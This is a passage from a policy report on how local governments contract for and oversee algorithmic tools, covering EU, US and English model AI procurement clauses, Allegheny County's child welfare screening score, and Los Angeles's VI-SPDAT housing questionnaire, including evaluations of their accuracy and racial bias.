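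Buyers can choose between two versions. The full version is for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as AI that assesses who qualifies for benefits. The light version is for other systems that could still endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, according to Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map*. While the Act was under negotiation, Sanchez-Graells expected most AI purchases to fall under the light version, and worried that buyers might choose it to avoid the stricter terms. A cautious buyer can also use the full version for a system that is not high-risk. The system described in its terms can even be software that does not legally count as AI, so The Hague could use it for the rules-based software that checks its benefit applications.

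The clauses are a schedule to be attached to a contract. The 2023 draft had no terms on acceptance, payment or liability, and the official commentary on the 2025 edition says that the clauses are not a full agreement. Sanchez-Graells complains that the commentary gives buyers little help with fitting the clauses into the rest of the contract.

### American and English counterparts

The GovAI Coalition's Vendor Agreement, a template that cities attach to purchasing contracts as an addendum, has ten provisions on matters such as performance, bias, human oversight, incidents and audits, according to the coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024). It also requires suppliers to complete a FactSheet and keep it up to date. According to Polsky and Doty's *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (2024), suppliers must explain how the system generates its outputs and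 demonstrate that they manage bias effectively.

English councils have a set of questions instead of model clauses. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* has separate questions for the people who plan a purchase, run the tender, score the bids and manage the contract. The Association wrote the guide with the London Office of Technology and Innovation, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office. It explains councils' legal duties well, but each council has to turn the questions into contract terms itself. One passage is out of date because it treats the Data (Use and Access) Bill as pending. The bill became law in June 2025 and changed the rules on automated decisions.

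As of June 2026, the Information Commissioner had not yet published its planned guidance on buying AI. Lepper reported that the regulator had promised ministers a resource to help public bodies check data protection when they buy off-the-shelf cloud tools, with details to follow "in the coming months".

### Information and data

Under the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), the supplier must deliver technical documentation with the system. The documentation must allow the buyer or an outsider to judge whether the system meets the contract. It covers the main design choices, any models bought from other companies, signed and dated test reports, and accuracy for particular groups of people. American suppliers left much of this out of their FactSheets. The supplier cannot charge extra for the documentation unless the parties agree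 otherwise, so the buyer's main expense is paying someone who can understand the test reports to read them.

A separate, optional clause covers explaining a decision to the person affected. If the buyer includes it, the supplier must help explain what part the AI played in the decision and provide the technical information needed to check how it produced the result. A further option extends this duty to the source code and the choice of model. A city that buys a system for deciding on benefits should keep at least the basic explanation clause, because a caseworker can't make up for information the supplier hasn't provided when an applicant appeals.

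Buyers should settle these points before they sign. Polsky and Doty describe a supplier of translation software that refused to share its accuracy figure with an agency because the figure was proprietary. The agency was still comparing bids and could choose another company. In England, a secrecy agreement cannot release a council from its duties under freedom of information law, although exemptions for commercial interests may apply. The Association advises councils to tell bidders this at the start.

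The EU clauses give the buyer all rights to the data it provides and to anything collected or created under the contract, including versions that the supplier has cleaned or labelled. The supplier may use this data only to carry out the contract, unless an annex allows more. It must return the data in a common format when asked, or destroy it and provide evidence that it did so. To use these rights, the buyer has to list the datasets in the annex, so it needs someone who knows what data the service holds.

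Deleting the files may not be enough if the supplier has already trained a model on them. The Local Government Association warns that a model can retain personal data in encoded form after the council stops using it, so a council should decide before awarding the contract whether the supplier may train on its data. The guide also warns that some suppliers automatically flag sensitive text for one of their employees to review, to catch misuse of the tool. A social worker's notes about abuse could easily trigger this review, and the council can negotiate an exemption.

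### Testing before acceptance

The EU clauses require the supplier to test the system before delivery, against measures and thresholds set in advance. The buyer can insist on a test in its own environment. But the annex on accuracy contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. A city that cannot say how many errors it would tolerate will have trouble using the clause. The American officials who asked suppliers for figures they could not interpret struggled with the same question.

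The main contract must state what happens if the system fails. Otherwise the city may still have to pay even if tests show poor results. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), an organisation that works to improve public procurement, advises buyers to tie payments to tested functions and to results once the system is in use.

Some buyers ask the supplier for a guarantee instead. The *Artificial Intelligence Terms Annex* from WMATA, the transit authority for the Washington, D.C. area, requires contractors to promise that they have done "all appropriate and necessary testing" before they supply any AI, and that the outputs are reliable and free from discriminatory impact. This takes less effort from the buyer at the start, but it lets the supplier decide what testing is appropriate, and the buyer may only discover a disagreement after something has gone wrong.

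Testing also has to continue after the launch. In an example from the Local Government Association, a supplier reports that 95% of users are satisfied. The council's contract requires the supplier to break this figure down by group, and the breakdown shows that most of the dissatisfied users are Asian women over 75 who live in multigenerational households. Without that clause, the council would have had no right to the breakdown.

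### Audits, incidents and liability

On paper, the EU clauses give the buyer a strong right to audit the supplier, once a year and again after any substantial change to the system. The supplier must provide the necessary information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. If the auditor finds a breach, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for fixing it, and a supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions.

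The buyer also pays the auditor's costs and a reasonable fee for the supplier's time, unless the audit shows that the supplier has broken its obligations. For comparison, Amsterdam's outside consultancy on Smart Check cost €35,000. A city might spend that much on auditing a welfare system, but not on auditing a chatbot that costs €10,000 a year. Small buyers could share an audit of a product they all use, if their contracts let them share the findings.

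The clause also applies only to the supplier. If a small company builds its product on another firm's language model, the auditor can inspect that company's offices but may learn little about the model.

Incident clauses differ mainly in who has to act first. Everett, Washington, drafted *AI Supplemental Terms* for a contract with the supplier Govstream. They define an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving the AI, including false information, harmful bias and exposure of sensitive data. This definition is usefully broad, but Govstream must investigate and report promptly only when the city asks, so the city has to notice the problem first. WMATA's contractors must report material risks without being asked. Under the EU clauses, a supplier that has reason to think its system breaks the requirements must correct it immediately and inform the buyer.

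Buyers need records to find incidents themselves. The EU clauses require the system to keep automatic logs and the supplier to hand over any logs it holds when the contract ends. Real-time access to the logs is optional. It is worth having if somebody will read them, but the Dutch city that bought Avola did not even track error rates, and access to logs would not have changed that.

Liability terms decide who pays for damage. The EU clauses make the supplier cover third-party claims over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights, while the buyer covers equivalent claims arising from its own data. Everett's terms go much further, making Govstream responsible for third-party claims arising from any breach of the AI terms, any failure to follow AI laws, and anything it does or fails to do in providing the service. A promise to cover third-party claims may not cover a city's own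 costs, however. If bad advice led to 300 wrong benefit decisions, most of the expense might be staff time spent reopening the files, so the main contract should cover that too. The buyer can also recover only what the supplier or its insurer is able to pay, and the council keeps its own legal duties.

### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose a Dutch municipality has a three-year contract for an assistant that reads benefit applications and tells caseworkers which conditions an applicant seems not to meet. The supplier built it on a language model from a larger company. Before accepting it, the municipality tested it on 400 old applications, with a limit of 4% wrong advice. In the second year the larger company retires its model, and the supplier switches to a newer one. The municipality runs the same test again:

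| Applicants | Cases | Wrong advice, old model | Wrong advice, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 80 | 2 (2.5%) | 8 (10%) |
| Everyone else | 320 | 10 (3.1%) | 6 (1.9%) |
| Total | 400 | 12 (3%) | 14 (3.5%) |

The new model is still within the limit and is better than the old one for most people, but it gives wrong advice to four times as many self-employed applicants. Eighty cases are too few to be sure of the size of the problem, but they are enough to justify more testing before caseworkers rely on the new model.

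Under the full EU version, if the switch is a "Substantial Modification", the supplier would have to reassess the system and update the technical documentation, and the municipality could order an extra audit. The switch is a Substantial Modification if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if it affects whether the system meets the contract and the supplier did not plan for it in its original assessment.

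In this example, the supplier could argue that the change is not substantial because the error rate is still below 4%. If the municipality had also written a 4% limit for self-employed applicants into the accuracy annex, the new model would clearly break the contract and the supplier would have to correct it immediately. The numbers in the annex could therefore matter more than the wording of the clauses. The supplier could also have described future model changes as planned from the start, but the technical documentation must list planned changes, so the municipality can object before accepting the system.

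Even if the change is not substantial, the supplier must keep its risk documents current and pass on updated copies without delay. But the clauses do not require it to warn the municipality before switching models or to wait for approval, so caseworkers could use the new model for weeks before anyone repeated the test.

An American city that uses the GovAI Vendor Agreement would be entitled to an updated FactSheet. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) lets the city start a new AI review when a supplier changes a product's functions or releases a new version. The city would find the problem with self-employed applicants only if the FactSheet included results for them or the city ran its own test. Everett's terms would be more useful after a bad result, because they let the city have a feature switched off immediately.

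The English guide is the clearest about when a council should be told about a supplier's use of AI. It advises contract managers to include clauses that ensure the council is informed before a supplier "begins or amends use of AI". It also suggests requiring suppliers to tell the council when they add AI through an upgrade to ordinary software, which it calls "slipstreaming". The council should then review its equality and data protection assessments. This is good advice, but it gives a council no new right to notice unless the council puts such clauses in its contracts.

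Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, proposing that buyers specify how they approve model updates, how users learn about changes in behaviour, and which critical functions must remain stable. They have not tried this in real purchases. For the benefits assistant, a workable clause might give the municipality 60 days' notice, access to the new version for testing, and the right to withhold it from caseworkers until it passes. At ten minutes per answer, checking 400 applications would take one caseworker about 67 hours, or nearly two weeks.

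The supplier may be unable to keep the old model running, because the larger company makes that decision. A promise never to change the model would therefore be worth little. A clause that lets the municipality leave without a penalty if the replacement fails its test would be more realistic. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* similarly warns that demands suppliers can't meet can drag out negotiations or make them fail.

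### Suspension, lock-in and exit

The EU clauses require a high-risk system to have a stop button or something equivalent, and to let staff ignore or reverse its output. The main contract has to settle whether the municipality keeps paying while the system is off. Everett's terms cover more of the process, giving Govstream 30 days to solve a problem once the city notifies it. The company can, for instance, change the feature, limit it or replace it with something that doesn't use AI. It must then show that the feature is ready or confirm that it isn't suitable.

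Suspending an AI system is only practical if the service can run without it. Rotterdam could return to random selection, and Amsterdam to its caseworkers. A council that has cut its call centre after buying a chatbot may have no staff to answer calls. The Local Government Association suggests asking bidders what fallback they would provide. The council should also cost its own fallback, including the staff it would need.

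Contracts can also last longer than the technology stays useful. Some US state government AI contracts run for a decade or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation. Particularly for novel uses, the Association recommends shorter terms and break clauses, which let a council end the contract early at agreed points. Both may raise the price because the supplier has less guaranteed income.

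A buyer that changes supplier needs its data and a way to connect the new product to its other software. The Open Contracting Partnership recommends securing open interfaces, full access to data and help with the transition. The EU clauses return the buyer's data and logs but do not transfer the model. Rotterdam could retrain its fraud model for years because Accenture had handed it over. Most buyers of a standard product will have to start again with a new one, and should keep their test cases to compare the two.

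### What the EU AI Act requires of public users

The AI Act gives public bodies duties that apply regardless of their contracts. A municipality that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also monitor the system and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. If the municipality has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator.

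Before first using such a system, public bodies must usually carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. They describe how they will use the system, how often and for how long, whom it is likely to affect and what harm it could do to them. They also explain how staff will oversee it and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They notify the regulator of the results and update the assessment when something in it changes. The municipality in the example should therefore review its assessment when it discovers the errors for self-employed applicants. The EU clauses include an optional clause that obliges the supplier to help with the assessment.

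The 2026 amendments postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include decisions on public benefits. Systems that public authorities already use by then have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly first. Replacing the underlying model might be such a change, so a supplier that does this could bring the municipality's deadline forward by more than two years.

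Municipalities don't have to wait, because a contract binds the supplier from the agreed date. But Sanchez-Graells argues in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available* that the model clauses copy the Act's weaknesses. For example, the supplier judges whether the risks that remain after its precautions are acceptable. A city that disagrees should set its own limits in the annexes.

### Has anyone enforced these clauses?

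There appears to be no public example of a local authority using one of these AI clauses to force a supplier to open its system to an audit, undo a model change or pay compensation. Some authorities may have done so privately, since contract disputes often end in confidential settlements. The clauses are also fairly new, and cities acquire much of their AI without negotiating a contract.

Such terms may also be uncommon. The Federation of American Scientists is urging US states to adopt standard AI clauses and to require supplier fact sheets before awarding or renewing a contract, which suggests that many states do neither yet. Local governments may do better or worse than states, but they generally have fewer lawyers.

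A clause can still be useful if nobody enforces it in court. A supplier that has agreed to an audit may answer a difficult question to avoid one, and a contract manager can point to a deadline instead of asking for a favour. This is plausible, but there is little evidence of how often it happens. Buyers that use the EU clauses could provide some evidence by publishing their audit conclusions, which the contract already allows them to do.

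## Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool

An audit right is of little use to a local government that has nobody to carry out the audit. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has people who can do this work. Its Department of Human Services keeps a permanent analytics team and a data warehouse that combines records from its many services. Since August 2016, the staff who screen calls to its child welfare hotline have used a risk score, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help decide which families to investigate.

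Outside researchers designed the tool for the county. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services sought proposals in 2014 with support from the Richard King Mellon Foundation, according to its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand led the team it chose, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. The department also hired a consultancy to study how it introduced the tool and a Stanford researcher to measure the tool's effects, and it published an ethics review. The county owns the tool, so it can change the model or let outsiders examine it without asking a supplier.

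### From a call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report of abuse, but lets them dismiss reports of problems such as neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. The tool scores these discretionary reports. The screener notes the allegation, looks up the household's members in the data warehouse and runs the tool.

The developers trained the first version on nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 pieces of information available for each (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The sources include child welfare history, birth records, and records from mental health and drug treatment, jail, probation, and Medicaid (the public health insurance for people on low incomes), according to the Associated Press investigation *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare* (Ho and Burke, 2023).

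At first the tool predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the child would be removed from home. The county dropped the prediction about new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The current model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The county's website calls this the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm", but a judge may remove a child who would have been safe at home, and some children suffer harm that no agency hears about.

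The developers ranked the children in their test data by probability and divided them into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 means a child would have been in the riskiest 5%. Even so, judges remove fewer than half of the children with that score. The screener doesn't see a score for each child, only one result for the household:

| Household | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
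| A score of 18 or more, and a child under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate |
| No score above 12, and every child at least 7 | "Low-risk protocol" | Dismiss |
| Any other | The highest child's score | None |

Supervisors can override the defaults and regularly do. The investigator never sees the score, and neither do the family or their lawyer.

The household rule can have odd results. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, gives the example of three children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The child welfare report concerns the five-year-old, but the teenager's score puts the family into the high-risk protocol.

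### Did decisions improve?

The county says that before 2016 its screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here seems to mean the tool's own score, so these figures mainly show that screeners disagreed with the tool. The children's later outcomes are a better test of which was right.

The county commissioned two evaluations from Stanford. The second, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool existed with about 20,000 reported after October 2019, adjusting for differences such as age, race and earlier reports. As a check, it also looked at abuse reports, about a fifth of the total, which the county investigates whatever the score. If an outcome changed just as much for those families, something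 other than the tool was probably responsible.

| Change after the tool's introduction | Discretionary reports | Abuse reports |
|---|---|---|
| Share investigated | Up 2 percentage points | Always investigated |
| Investigated families accepted for services | Down 8 points (20%) | Down 3.8 points (18%) |
| Children removed within 180 days of an investigated report | Down 2.7 points (33%) | Down 1.5 points (33%) |

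Removals fell by a third in both groups, so the tool may have contributed little to the decline. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services drew a more favourable conclusion in its own summary of the study, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). It stressed that the drop after abuse reports was smaller in absolute terms and not statistically significant.

The evidence on dismissed reports is better. After a dismissal, the chance that a new report within 180 days would lead to services fell by 41%, with no similar fall after abuse reports. But a family with a low score will probably score low again, and screeners may dismiss the second report for that reason. New reports of any kind, which the tool does not control, fell by only 5%.

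Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince call the improvements modest, which seems about right. They could not separate the tool's effects from those of the policy changes that came with it, and the pandemic began midway through the later period. The first evaluation, from 2019, had also found some improvement, but Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) points out that part of that improvement faded.

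### When the scores were wrong

For some time after the launch, a fault in the county's system gave screeners wrong scores. Some database queries returned zero instead of the real value, so the calculation could miss, for instance, a parent's earlier contact with the agency. The county fixed the fault and was open about it, which gave De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a rare chance to study whether people notice when a risk score is wrong. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the ones screeners had seen.

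Screeners were good at catching scores that were too low. Among reports displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They also seem to have picked the right families. After investigation, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

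Screeners did less well with false alarms. At the time, they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with a removal score of 18 or more. They investigated 66% of the reports that carried this label and 57% of those given it by mistake, compared with about 45% of all reports. Some of the mislabelled families were probably fairly high-risk anyway, but the label may well have led to some needless investigations.

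De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still open the original records and had learned to use them before the tool arrived. New staff who have always had a score may be less able to work without one. Most of the errors were also small. Screeners saw only the score, not the zeros used to calculate it, and although they corrected many individual cases, there is no sign that they recognised the general fault.

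Later interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, which the county summarises in its 2024 paper, help explain why. Despite training, screeners did not know which data the tool used or how much each item counted. Some reran it with slightly different data to work this out, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Some also felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it.

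The county plans better training and individual feedback on overrides. The feedback could help screeners learn from their mistakes, but they could easily take it as a warning not to override the tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found little sign in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they blindly followed the scores. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and noticed extreme ones, but rarely changed their decisions to match a score.

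### Race, with and without the screeners

The county adopted the tool partly to reduce racial bias, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of research by Cheng and colleagues. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites figures from that research. If the county had followed the tool automatically, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With screeners making the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

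This seems to contradict *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), which found that the tool reduced racial gaps. It compared the gaps before and after the tool's launch, using reports that the tool did not affect to account for other changes. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap in investigations fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

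Both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool against the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them against screeners who didn't have it. Together, the studies suggest that screeners with the tool produce a smaller gap than either screeners or the tool alone, which is a good argument against automating the decision.

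The second finding needs more caution, because Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were assessing a tool they had designed. The county nevertheless lists the study among "other independent studies", along with a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, in which the racial gap in investigations halved. Grimon and Mills (2025) disclose in *Better Together?* that the trial belongs to a research programme the two developers lead. These ties don't make the results wrong, and Rittenhouse and colleagues published a revised version of their study in an academic journal in July 2026. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the Allegheny tool did not significantly change racial disparities in its first 17 months.

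The county also advertises that the Stanford evaluation found "100% of gap eliminated" for removals. Neither its summary nor its 2024 paper, which repeats the figure, marks that result as statistically significant. Nobody knows how common maltreatment really is in each group, so a smaller gap does not prove that the county is protecting children more fairly.

### The ACLU audit

The county gave the ACLU's auditors its records without names, the weights of several versions of the model and three months of live data from 2021. The auditors found that individual Black children had fairly similar scores to other children. But once the county's rules turned these scores into one result per household, 33% of Black households were "high risk", compared with 20% of other households.

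Taking the highest score in a household pushes everyone upwards. By design, about 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one of three children would do so is

1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%.

Siblings share many of the same records, so the true figure is lower. But Black households also scored higher on average than other households of the same size, so household size does not explain the racial gap.

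The auditors then retrained the model without certain data, starting with juvenile probation, because 27% of Black households had a member who had been on it at some time, compared with 9% of other households. The model's "area under the curve", which measures how well it ranks cases, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing every input that recorded whether someone had *ever* been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for benefits had the same small effect.

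This measure covers the whole ranking, but the scores matter most near 18, so a small overall change could hide a larger one there. Still, the result makes it hard for the county to defend these inputs on accuracy alone, including ones a parent can't change, such as a week spent in jail 20 years ago.

The auditors studied a version of the tool that the county had replaced by the time they published, though they believed several of its design choices remained. They asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by publication. The county's 2024 review of research on the tool does not list the audit in its references.

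### Disability and the Justice Department

The auditors also found pairs of people whose records differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had ever used the county's behavioural health services. Therapy that a parent pays for privately does not appear in these records. Those with a history of using the county's services scored up to three points higher, which can raise a family's score from 15 to 18, where the default is an investigation.

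In January 2023, Ho and Burke reported that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were examining whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities. Several people had filed complaints the previous autumn. The lawyer Robin Frank filed one for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care.

The county said it had not heard from the Justice Department, and the developers said they were unaware of any scrutiny. The county had dropped some disability inputs in earlier updates. It defended the disability data as "predictive of the outcomes" and added that parents with disabilities may need more support. But such data can predict child removals because agencies and judges treat disabled parents more harshly. Traci LaLiberte, a disability researcher at the University of Minnesota, objected that the tool was assessing characteristics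 people can't change instead of their behaviour.

No public finding or lawsuit appears to have followed. In October 2026 the county's website still described the tool as in use.

### What it would take to copy Allegheny

The data warehouse alone is a large undertaking. In 2017 it held more than 640 million records from 29 kinds of service, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017). Staff have to maintain the data feeds, update the model and prepare files for researchers. The county can spread some of this cost across programmes, because its Department of Human Services has also used data models to prioritise people for housing since 2017.

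New York City is also big enough to have its own child welfare model, but a small authority would have too little data to build one easily, even if it could afford the staff. A county one-twentieth the size of Allegheny would have had about 3,900 referrals to train on. If one in 20 had ended in a removal, the data would have included fewer than 200 removals, and far fewer for any one racial group. Small authorities would do better to share a model and an analytics team, or not to use a score.

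Local governments that use a similar tool can copy the cheaper parts of Allegheny's approach. They can store the inputs, the score the screener saw and the decision, and give a local university access to these records. They can also recalculate a random sample of scores every month. If a fault affects one score in 20, a sample of 100 will include at least one wrong score more than 99% of the time.

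### What the county did not ask

The county could deal with faults that had a technical solution, such as the missing data and the poor choice of re-reports as an outcome. Its staff also had all the data they needed to calculate the 33% and 20% themselves. But the developers' reports generally measured the tool's performance on individual children, although screeners see households. As in Rotterdam, only outsiders asked the question. Outside researchers also discovered how little the screeners understood about the tool.

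Other objections concern what the county should do, and better modelling can't resolve them. In 2022 Stapleton and colleagues held discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants worried about surveillance and racism, thought the money would be better spent on families, and wanted affected families to have more say. The county replied that the concerns "did not appear justified" and pointed to the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence is relevant to the worry about racism, but not to how the county should spend its money.

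Pandey and Saxena looked for affected families in the official documents about the tool. They found six community meetings, but the only outside participants named were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Families may have attended without being mentioned, but nobody recorded a discussion of whether the county should treat signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child. The ethics review also largely left out that question, because it relied on the argument that a more accurate tool is more ethical.

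The elected county council could decide some of these matters, including which records the tool uses, whether one teenager's score should determine the result for a whole family, and whether parents may see that result. The analytics team could tell councillors how much each choice would reduce accuracy. The ACLU has already calculated this for the juvenile probation data.

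## Housing scores in Los Angeles and English councils

Allegheny County commissioned its own tool and could change it. Los Angeles ranked homeless people for more than ten years using a questionnaire that two outside organisations had written for general use. English councils bought risk scores for housing benefit claims from companies, and later received lists of suspect claims from the national welfare department. In both Los Angeles and England, local staff applied methods they had not designed and received residents' complaints.

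### A free questionnaire

The VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool) is a list of questions that a case manager reads aloud to a homeless person. Answers earn points, which the case manager adds up, and the tool involves no machine learning. The consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions launched it in 2013 for a campaign to house 100,000 people. According to OrgCode, the usual alternatives were luck, housing as a reward for good behaviour, or first come, first served.

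The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) did much to spread the VI-SPDAT. Since 2012, HUD has required communities that take its homelessness funding to assess people in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first. It let them choose the tool, but in a 2015 report it named the VI-SPDAT as one way to comply, while noting that the evidence for it was limited. By then, more than one in four of the roughly 400 regional bodies that receive the funding had reported using it (Rice, Milburn, Vayanos and colleagues, 2023, *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement*). The questionnaire was free, so communities could adopt it without a purchasing review. OrgCode later called the free download "potentially a mistake", because each community used the tool in its own way.

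The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), a joint city and county agency, was responsible for the questionnaire in Los Angeles. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports about 75,000 homeless people in January 2024 and 22,266 permanent homes in the system, most of them already occupied.

### From answers to a place in the queue

The adult version has 35 questions, and the case manager turns the answers into 16 components worth one point each. People aged 60 or over get an extra point, so scores run from 0 to 17. The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.’s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023) gives the example of two questions, one on whether the person has been attacked since becoming homeless and the other on whether they have threatened or tried to harm themselves or anyone else. Answering "yes" to either or both earns one point for risk of harm. Other components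 have a minimum, such as four ambulance rides in six months.

Such a coarse scale can miss urgent cases. Hazel Lopez of The People Concern, a housing non-profit, described a terminally ill cancer patient who might have scored low because they had not been homeless for long. Her organisation had to appeal to LAHSA directly.

When a flat became free, staff called matchers first applied the building's conditions, such as a minimum age or military service, then worked down the list by score. "We filter our 17s, our 16s, and 15s", one matcher said in The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023). This fits LAHSA's records, in which more than 33% of adults who scored 17 had a match and were waiting to move in, compared with under 9% of those who scored 11. The records include only each person's latest status, so they don't show how many people at each score eventually got a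 home.

Case managers had instructions not to volunteer the score or explain how it worked. Some had started the job a week earlier and had no training, while others were known for giving everyone on their caseload a 17. Chantel Jones, who lived in a shelter on skid row, scored too low for housing and kept asking why, but her case manager did not know. Later she answered the questions again with a case manager she trusted, said more about her drinking and mental health, and scored higher. About a year after that, she moved into a studio flat.

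### The Markup's analysis

Jones is Black, and the reporters wanted to know whether her low score was part of a pattern. They used California's public records law to get 158,509 assessments from January 2016 to October 2022. They excluded families' assessments because the file described only the head of the household, which left 139,931 assessments of single adults and young people. They counted how many people in each group reached LAHSA's "high acuity" band, which for adults began at 12 points.

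| Share with a high-acuity score | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 2016 to 2022 | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Adults, 2021 only | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Young people, 2021 only | 67% | 56% | 46% |

The gaps narrowed only slightly when the reporters adjusted for age, sex, military service, year and part of the county. No single question explained the gaps. White adults earned points more often than Black adults on every component. The largest difference was on substance use, where 35% of white adults and 24% of Black adults got the point. Among young people, the largest gap was on mental health, where 45% of white and 30% of Black young people got the point.

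A lower average score is not necessarily a mistake. Black people made up about 9% of the county's population but 30% of its homeless people. If discrimination in housing and jobs pushes fairly healthy people into homelessness, Black homeless people could have fewer medical problems on average. The social policy researcher Dennis Culhane offered The Markup another explanation, that Black people are more reluctant to tell a stranger about their dealings with doctors and the police. The scores alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

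Rice and colleagues, at the University of Southern California and the University of California, Los Angeles, went further by linking scores to county records of later deaths, jail stays, hospital admissions and psychiatric holds. They found that the questionnaire was "not much more accurate than a random guess" at predicting these events. Black and Latino people generally got lower scores than white people even when they were more likely to come to harm. These findings make Culhane's explanation, or something like it, much more convincing.

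The researchers' measure of harm has a weakness, since jail records partly reflect whom the police arrest. Similar records in Allegheny County could make a family more likely to be investigated, whereas in Los Angeles they move a person up the queue for a home. An error in Los Angeles therefore does less damage to the person it concerns, although somebody else waits longer.

LAHSA accepted that the questionnaire could favour some racial groups but said this did not affect who got housing. A report it published in 2018 had found Black people slightly overrepresented in its permanent housing programmes and Latino people slightly underrepresented. The Markup could not test the claim, because LAHSA's data did not separate people it had placed from those who had found a home themselves. LAHSA may have been right, but if so, it may be because case managers could argue for people whose scores seemed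 too low, not because the scores were fair.

### The makers withdraw

OrgCode had already announced in December 2020, in *The Time Seems Right*, that communities should gradually phase out the questionnaire. So many had built it into their databases and procedures that the system "may come to a grinding halt" if they dropped the questionnaire too fast. OrgCode ended support for the first two versions soon afterwards and promised help with the third only until 2022.

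In a later message, OrgCode agreed with critics that it had not designed the tool with race or gender in mind. It added that whenever it tried to include either as a criterion, it was advised that this would break fair housing law. It also complained that communities had treated a "Decision Assistance Tool" as a decision-making tool. The complaint fairly describes matchers who start with the people who scored 17, but a designer that gives overworked staff thousands of names with a number beside each should expect them to sort by the number.

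OrgCode had a team of five and no outside funding for the questionnaire. Los Angeles had no contract requiring anyone to fix it, and kept using the adult version for more than four years after the announcement.

### Nineteen questions instead of 35

A Los Angeles committee on homelessness among Black people recommended research on the questionnaire in December 2018. Charitable foundations paid for the project, which ran from March 2020 to May 2023. An advisory board of about 20 people, most of whom had been homeless, helped Rice and colleagues decide which outcomes should count as harm. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of the questionnaire's existing questions that, with new weights, predicted those outcomes well and treated racial groups alike. The board found the first result too short, and the final version had 19 questions.

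In tests on past data, the new scoring raised one measure of accuracy by 11%. It also cut the researchers' measure of bias from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black people and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latino people.

The board also rewrote most of the 19 questions. For example, one question originally asked people whether they sold painkillers or took them other than as prescribed. The suggested version asks whether they sell medication to support themselves, and promises that a "yes" will not lead to punishment. The new wording is clearly better, but the researchers had calculated the weights from answers to the old wording. If people answer more frankly, as the board hoped, the accuracy and bias figures may no longer hold. The pilot could not settle this because it tested only whether 18 case managers and 49 clients were comfortable with the questions. Rice and colleagues therefore urged Los Angeles to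 keep checking who gets housed.

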